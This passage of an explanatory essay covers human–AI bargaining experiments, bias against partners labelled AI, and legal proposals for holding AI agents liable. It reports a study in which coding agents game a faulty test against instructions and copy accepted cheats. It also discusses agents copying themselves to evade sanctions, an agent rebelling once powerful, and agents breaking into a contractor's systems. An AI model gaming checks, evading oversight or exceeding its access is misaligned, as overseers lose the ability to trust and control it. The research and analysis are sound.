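People can also keep some of the decisions for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped in a different way in each game. As an adviser, it suggested a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, and the others could not tell whether they had.

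When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But only access to the delegate seemed to improve a group's results. Groups in an earlier study without AI had achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain, and groups with the delegate achieved about 0.084 more. This difference was statistically significant before correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10). It would also put these groups at about 0.62, above the 0.595 that the agents scored when they played only each other in simulations, which suggests that luck may account for some of the improvement.

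Zhu and colleagues think people weakened the model's advice. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposals, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and only about 30% of those who consulted the coach changed their offer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accepted proposals made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as those made by the delegate. The main difference was in the trades people proposed without help, which were worth more in the delegate games. Good offers from delegates may have improved the trades available to everyone, or skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand rather than give up control. Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took about ten seconds to reply.

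Preferring the adviser is reasonable when an agent has little information about its principal. In the chip game, the model had each player's exact values, so a human check added little. But in Project Deal, an adviser would have let the snowboarder turn down the deal.

### Partners labelled as AI

An agent's results also depend on how people treat it. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, three people divided 12 points, and any two of them could close a deal. Players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less than those labelled "Human". When a "Human" player faced one opponent with each label, their first proposal gave the other "Human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. Players labelled "AI" were left out of the final deal slightly more often, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from getting smaller shares when they were included. They earned less even in deals that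 all three players accepted.

A different game produced no such penalty. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three, with a simple program labelled either human or AI as the fourth member. In each of ten rounds, players put up to 100 tokens into a shared account, and the experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally. People contributed about as much with either label, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than five tokens.

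This is probably because players saw only the group's total. They could not see what the AI had paid, and they could not withhold money from it without also withholding money from the two other people. A bargaining offer, by contrast, gives each player a separate share. If this explanation is right, people penalize an AI only when they can single it out, and Mara's agent could face that penalty whenever it negotiates with a person. She could avoid the penalty by hiding that she uses an agent, but that would mislead the people she deals with.

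Suspicion can also affect how people explain a failure. In another version of the 2022 game, three people played alongside three programs. Of the 15 people whose groups failed, 12 thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more. None of these experiments used a language model that could argue its case, so people may treat today's agents differently.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

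When agents work in teams, they also learn from each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming task, but one of the tests that checked its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. Agents were told not to use any trick to get past it, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also see code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it.

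The following results come from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

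Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission, since changing only the label changed how often they copied the same code. But they also learned a method that worked from the cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. When agents in teams knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

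The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figure of 94% describes that model rather than AI agents in general. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass.

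Even so, these agents cheated against explicit instructions, so the results add a cause of dishonesty that the die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues could not detect. An agent writing flat listings might likewise copy a false claim about pets from other listings a platform had approved, even if its owner had told it to be accurate. Nobody has tested this, but if it happens, an honest principal's risk depends partly on what other people's agents do.

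Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring warnings arrive before then. A letting platform, for example, would check a claim about pets before approving the listing. It is still unknown whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents copying it.

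## Proposals for assigning duties to people or to agents

If Mara's agent copied a false claim about pets from other landlords' listings, Mara might have done nothing wrong, and the agent would have no money to compensate Tomas. Several proposals assign duties in advance for such cases. Some give every duty to a person or an ordinary company. Others give certain duties to the agents themselves, or to a new kind of company that agents run, and back those duties with money that a court can take.

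### Authorised agency

In Undark, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi proposes authorised agency as an alternative to AI personhood. It begins with an "authority envelope", which lists what an agent may do, to whom, with what data and under what conditions. Permission to use email, for example, would be too vague. The envelope would need to specify the kinds of message, the recipients, the purposes, and when the agent must stop or ask.

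A publicly named "human-of-record" approves the agent's limits and answers for what it does, even when it exceeds them. That person can pause or disable the agent at any time, without having to argue with it or face a penalty from an institution. Records must make each action traceable to the person who authorised it.

Mara's envelope might allow her agent to answer questions about the flat only from a list of facts she had checked, and require it to refer all other questions to her. This would probably have prevented the false statement if software enforced the limit. A written limit alone would not stop a model from making up an answer.

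The human-of-record rule gives Tomas somebody to complain to, but it could put the blame on someone with little control, which Elish called a moral crumple zone. Schiavi insists that the named person must have real authority, which rules out a junior employee who cannot stop the agent. Mara can stop her agent, but she still cannot correct its model. The rule would be fairer if the provider also had to name someone to answer for the parts it controls.

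Public naming also reduces privacy. It seems reasonable for an agent that publishes attacks on people, Schiavi's main example, but excessive for one that asks about flats on Tomas's behalf.

### A register of authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a more technical proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which combines a register of AI agents with software that checks what they do. The public entry would show that an agent acts for an identified person or company, but would not name them. The registrar would hold the name and disclose it when the law required, and the agent would give its principal's details to the parties it dealt with.

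For Mara, the system would work roughly like this:

1. Mara registers her letting agent and signs a mandate that states its powers in both ordinary language and code.
2. Before each act that the mandate covers, separate software compares the act with the mandate. It can allow the act, block it, refer it to Mara, or pass it to a central system that holds information the software lacks.
3. If Mara approves an act, the software carries out exactly what she saw and nothing else.
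4. Each subagent or copy gets its own entry beneath the entry of the agent that created it, and its powers can never exceed its creator's.
5. If Mara withdraws her agent's authority, every subagent below it loses its authority too.

An ordinary credential shows that an agent has permission to do something. This design would also apply the contracts and laws behind that permission, as they stand on the day. For high-stakes acts, two parties could each hold part of a credential so that neither could act alone. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. Except in an emergency, a commander had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's before mobilising 50 or more armoured troops. Mara and Tomas could split a credential in this way for the deposit on the flat.

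The design concentrates on checks before an act, on the grounds that penalties afterwards might not reach the agent. People learn the law partly from what happens when they or others break it. A child learns from being corrected, and a parent can supervise because the child acts at human speed. A company acts through people who learn in the same way. But if a court fines Mara, nothing ensures that her agent learns of it, and she cannot watch every action as it happens.

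This is a good description of how people use agents today, but it does not prove that penalties could never work on agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's simulation suggests that models change their choices when given information about a penalty. Someone would have to build the penalty into the agent's prompt or training, an engineering task that nobody is currently required to do.

The architecture's claimed benefits have not yet been tested. Its authors are preparing a simulation to measure how harm changes as more agents register, and they acknowledge that the effect would be largely limited to registered agents. They also disclose that two companies have filed patent applications on the design, so it has commercial interests behind it. The idea of a register does not depend on this particular design.

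### Bryson's case against legal personhood

Blycha and colleagues report that no AI system had legal personhood by November 2026. The nearest exceptions are decentralised autonomous organisations, which operate partly through code. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise some of these organisations as legal entities, but not any AI systems inside them.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long opposed making machines legal persons. *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which Bryson wrote with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, accepts that legislatures could do so but argues that it would be morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. People could use an "electronic person" to avoid liability, leaving their victims with a claim against something that cannot pay and does not care whether it loses. In earlier work, Bryson argued that people should treat robots as property,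 since people decide how to build them and need not build machines to which they owe anything.

Companies are legal persons too, and people sometimes use them to avoid debts. But a company's directors can lose their jobs or face personal liability, whereas, as Blycha and colleagues write, "you cannot put an AI system in jail". The concern about unpaid victims is strongest if a machine has legal personhood but no assets, and weaker if it must hold enough money to cover the harm it could cause. Bryson's moral point would still hold, because a society could require such a fund without owing the machine anything.

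### Personhood in parts

Leibo and colleagues also argue that people choose whether to grant personhood, rather than discover it in a machine. Schiavi similarly calls personhood a social technology for allocating duties, but concludes that machines should not have it. Leibo and colleagues conclude that societies can choose to use only the parts of personhood they need.

One proposal draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which treats ownership as a bundle of separate rights. A farmer, for example, might have the right to work a field but not to sell it. Likewise, an AI agent could be allowed to make contracts and pay damages but not to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

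Existing law contains very different bundles of rights and duties. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of its role as an ancestor of the local Māori people. The river's bundle consists mainly of duties that people owe it. For AI agents that cause harm, Leibo and colleagues look instead to maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software, much as courts can arrest ships. If a foreign ship damages a pier and its owner is hidden behind several shell companies, a court can have the ship arrested without anyone having to believe that the ship intended anything. If the owner does not come forward and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the damages.

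The comparison is weaker for agents that own nothing. A ship is valuable and hard to replace, but a court that seized Mara's subagent would get only a prompt, and anybody with a copy could start another one. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that a court could seize the registration that would give the agent the right to do business. Losing it would be a penalty only if the agent could not easily get a new one.

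Where an agent has a known owner, they draw on the *peculium* of Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave to trade with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. If Mara's agent had a fund of 1,500 euros, Tomas could collect that much of his 2,000 euros without proving that Mara had been careless. He would bear the other 500 unless some other rule let him claim it from her.

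The Roman arrangement depended on treating people as property, so it offers no moral model, but its financial mechanism can be used without that. O'Keefe and colleagues also separate duties from rights, but they rely mainly on developers to build agents that obey the law, whereas a fund would pay when an agent broke it.

### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues think it would not be enough to require every AI agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, whether an owner or a guardian. An owner may sell or destroy the agent, while a guardian must look after its affairs for its benefit, as a company's directors do for the company. An owner might profit from the agent and then argue that its decision was impossible to control or foresee, and sometimes no sponsor can be found.

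Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, until it harms someone. It need not be malicious. Businesses might have come to trust it to settle disputes, and its rulings might have been sensible until conditions changed. Switching it off could then harm everyone who relied on it, much like the failure of a major bank.

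An agent whose owner has died would often still have a legal owner, since property usually passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. But an heir who has never heard of the agent cannot supervise it, and a court may not be able to trace the heir. The problem is worse when someone deliberately hides ownership, or when the agent comes from open-source code that people in many countries wrote. The case for sanctioning such agents directly therefore depends less on whether an owner exists than on whether a court can find and reach that owner in time.

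### Registration by name or by relationships

A penalized agent could copy itself and return under a new name, just as some business owners close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of register that could make this harder.

An *individualist* register gives each agent a permanent, non-transferable identifier. The registrar checks who operates the agent and what code it runs, and may demand a deposit. An agent that commits a serious wrong loses its registration and any deposit, and other agents must refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a wrongdoer. Similar agents that had no part in the wrong are not affected.

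A *relational* register identifies an agent by its connections in a network, such as those to its supervisor, the agents it works with and its organisation. An agent can register only if a supervisor agrees to monitor it, and others in the network may also have to approve. If the agent causes harm, it faces the heaviest sanction, but its supervisor may lose some powers and the agents it works with may go on probation. A replacement agent would need a new supervisor and organisation willing to take the same risk.

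The relational approach suits Mara's subagent, which does not last long enough to build its own record. Its registration would point to the letting agent that supervised it. But shared penalties also fall on agents that had nothing to do with the false statement. These penalties could encourage agents to report one another, as Leibo and colleagues expect, or to keep quiet about a mistake that would damage the whole group's reputation.

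With either register, the companies that supply AI models could refuse to run unregistered agents. This is practical when a few companies run most of the models, but much harder when anyone can download a model and run it privately. Leibo and colleagues also warn against allowing a market in proof of being human. Poor people might sell their credentials to AI agents, which would mostly use them to escape sanctions.

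### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a more complete legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It resembles an ordinary company except that AI systems manage it:

1. **A human owns it.** A public registry records the owner and any later change of ownership.
2. **An AI system manages it.** The owner gives one or more AI managers a master key, a secret digital code that proves they are acting for the A-corp.
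3. **The manager delegates.** It issues limited tokens to other AI systems. One might be able to inspect a home network but not change it, while another could spend up to $100.
4. **Each act carries a certificate.** A bank or customer checks the digital signature against the registry. An act with a valid signature is the A-corp's act, and an act without one is not.
5. **The A-corp has something to lose.** It owns money, computing power and other property in its own name, and people can sue it. A court can take its assets.

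These rules avoid many of the questions that arise in agency law. The A-corp could not escape a contract by arguing that a subagent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise only the A-corp. The registry could also publish the limits of each token. If Mara's letting agent tried to accept 1,400 euros with a token that required at least 1,500, the registry would show Tomas's agent that the signature did not cover the deal.

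The owner would normally lose no more than their stake. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and they are open to changing it if experience shows that owners should pay more. In the long run, they want the law to require AI agents to act in public only through A-corps.

### Would competition sort agents by their goals?

Human ownership provides thin identity, which links an act to a person. Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would provide thick identity by sorting AI systems into units with coherent goals. Courts would not have to inspect those goals or even count the systems.

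An AI agent can do nothing without resources, especially computing power, so a manager that controls an A-corp's resources has a reason to keep them away from systems with other goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance held the master key, it might let the other research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets.

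Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects until it runs out. The A-corps that survive should be those that act as if they had one consistent set of goals. A fine would then threaten those goals, so managers would have a reason to prevent further wrongs.

Competition probably does push in this direction, but many ordinary companies survive for decades with managers who pursue their own interests at the owners' expense, the problem that Jensen and Meckling analysed. An A-corp with a valuable patent or a loyal customer base could also survive a good deal of internal conflict.

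The argument also requires that losing the A-corp's assets stops the agent. An agent that buys computing power with the A-corp's money would stop, but if Mara's subscription paid for the servers, her agent would keep running after a court had emptied the A-corp's account.

Arbel and colleagues say their system works whether or not copies of an agent care about each other, as long as the copies are inside the same A-corp. But a popular model would probably manage thousands of A-corps. If its instances shared a goal, one A-corp could break the law, pass the gains to another and go bankrupt. As in the case of Anna and Betty, the legal boundary would be in the wrong place. Courts can often reverse transfers made to escape creditors, but only if they discover them.

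Even perfectly coherent goals would not guarantee lawful behaviour. Suppose an A-corp lets flats and gains 300 euros from each false statement about pets. A misled tenant loses 2,000 euros, and one tenant in four recovers that amount in court. With 5,000 euros in assets, the A-corp loses an average of 500 euros per false statement, so honesty pays. With only 800 euros, it can never lose more than 800, so its average loss is 200 and lying pays. In general, lying pays when

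g > p × min(D, A),

where g is the gain, p the chance of having to pay, D the damages and A the assets. Here the A-corp needs more than 1,200 euros before honesty becomes the better choice. An A-corp with good prospects would also lose its future profits if it went bankrupt, which would make it more careful. One that was already failing would have little reason to be.

The owner can change this calculation by taking money out. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disagrees with the AI managers' goals might withdraw all the assets and close the A-corp. They think the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let the managers spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

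Huynh and colleagues' simulations showed that the agents with higher incomes are not always the best ones for everybody else. Competition between A-corps might therefore favour careful managers in some markets and free riders in others. Nobody has yet observed an A-corp, so the claim rests mainly on the analogy with human firms.

### Owners, criminals and agents that wait

Bryson's worry about shields applies to limited liability. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts already make owners pay personally when they put too little money into a company, mix its funds with their own or use it for fraud. An owner who ordered the harmful act would also be liable, and so would anyone who negligently built the system. These are real protections, but they require a victim to make a second, harder argument in court. Tomas is unlikely to do that for 2,000 euros. A compulsory minimum fund, like the digital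 peculium, would help him more.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki fears that algorithms that control companies would be useful mainly for crime, and has argued for banning them. Such companies could also move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would make crime harder, because each would have a known owner and sign everything it did. They think countries could deal with lax foreign rules by controlling access to their markets and to computing power.

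This answer is convincing for agents inside the system, but a criminal could register an A-corp in someone else's name or not register at all. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, some customers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not check. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to present certificates and businesses to verify them, and to hold a business jointly liable if it does not. Honest companies would have a strong reason to comply, but illegal markets would continue without certificates.

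Another objection is that an AI agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, and that an A-corp might help it reach that point sooner by giving it property. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would make those resources visible and open to confiscation. They also argue that the agent would have less reason to rebel if it could pursue its goals lawfully, and that other A-corps would want to defend the legal order they profited from.

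That reply works best while power is spread among many agents with different goals. Confiscation is least useful against an agent strong enough to ignore a court, which is the situation the objection describes. If most A-corps ran on the same model, the other A-corps might join the rebellion instead of resisting it.

Finally, humans could lose power gradually, without any rebellion, as A-corps came to control more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will produce great wealth with or without A-corps, and that without them the wealth may go to a few technology companies. They argue that people would still have the vote, so governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, or keep AI out of critical sectors. They show that A-corps are compatible with redistribution but give no reason to expect it. Whether voters could bring about such policies would depend on how much political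 influence A-corps and their owners had acquired by then.

### The proposals on three cases

**The false statement about pets** is best handled by rules for people. Authorised agency would make Mara answer for it, and a detailed envelope might have prevented it. Blycha and colleagues' software could also have caught it if Mara's mandate had required every claim about the flat, not just the rent, to match her notes and had named a person or model to check.

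Under the A-corp proposal, the statement would belong to whichever A-corp had signed it. If Mara owned that A-corp and it held only 500 euros, Tomas could collect 500 from it and would need grounds to claim the rest from her. He might be worse off than under present law, which often lets him claim the full 2,000 euros from Mara for breach of contract. A capped fund would have the same drawback if it replaced his claim against her, but not if it only guaranteed the first part of that claim. Setting up a company to sublet one flat also seems excessive, although a provider could run one A-corp for all its customers.

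**The ownerless agent** gives the opposite result. Authorised agency offers little once the human-of-record has died, beyond the conclusion that somebody should have stopped the agent earlier. Blycha and colleagues would require an agent to contact a central system at set intervals. If it failed to do so, it would lose its authority, and registered businesses would refuse to deal with it. This could stop the agent but would not by itself compensate anyone.

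Leibo and colleagues' approach would let a victim claim against the agent's own funds or insurance. A victim could similarly sue an A-corp while the courts worked out who had inherited it. Both approaches would work only if the owner had registered the agent before dying, or if the courts could still access the agent's money.

In the case of **the swarm from several providers**, a home network's agents got into a defence contractor's systems. Authorised agency would require a traceable path through every company involved, and that path would break wherever a company kept no records. Under Blycha and colleagues' design, each company's agents would have their own entries, and contracts between the companies would settle in advance who was liable. Both sides of each exchange would record which version of the contract they had applied, so investigators and courts would not have to rely on one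 side's account. A relational register would show which agent supervised which.

With A-corps, "Claude 6.1-Agent" would have had to sign its approval of the route, which would lead investigators to an A-corp and its owner. The agents in the story got into routers with default passwords, though, and logging in that way requires no certificate. The proposals could help investigators trace registered agents afterwards, but would have done much less to keep an unregistered one out.

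### What does not yet exist

Each proposal depends on laws, institutions or technology that are missing or incomplete:

| Proposal | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Authorised agency | A legal duty to name a responsible person, software that enforces detailed limits, and records that connect agents across companies |
| Blycha and colleagues' register | Registries that governments run or accredit, a full technical specification, evidence that it reduces harm, and enough users to make registration worthwhile |
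| Leibo and colleagues' bundles | Laws that let a court sanction an AI agent directly, rules on how much money each agent must hold, and a reliable way to recognise renamed copies |
| The A-corp | A new form of company, a public registry of owners and keys, compulsory certificates, and AI managers that reliably respond to the threat of losing assets |

Checking certificates is the easiest part. Web browsers already do it billions of times a day to confirm that websites are genuine, and Arbel and colleagues would build on the same methods. Getting enough people to demand a certificate is harder. A lighter version of their plan would begin with high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. It would probably not cover letting a flat until much later, so Tomas would have to rely on a platform that chose to require registration. If Mara's provider were based abroad,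 the platform's country would also have to recognise the foreign registry, and Arbel and colleagues expect international agreements on this to be slow.
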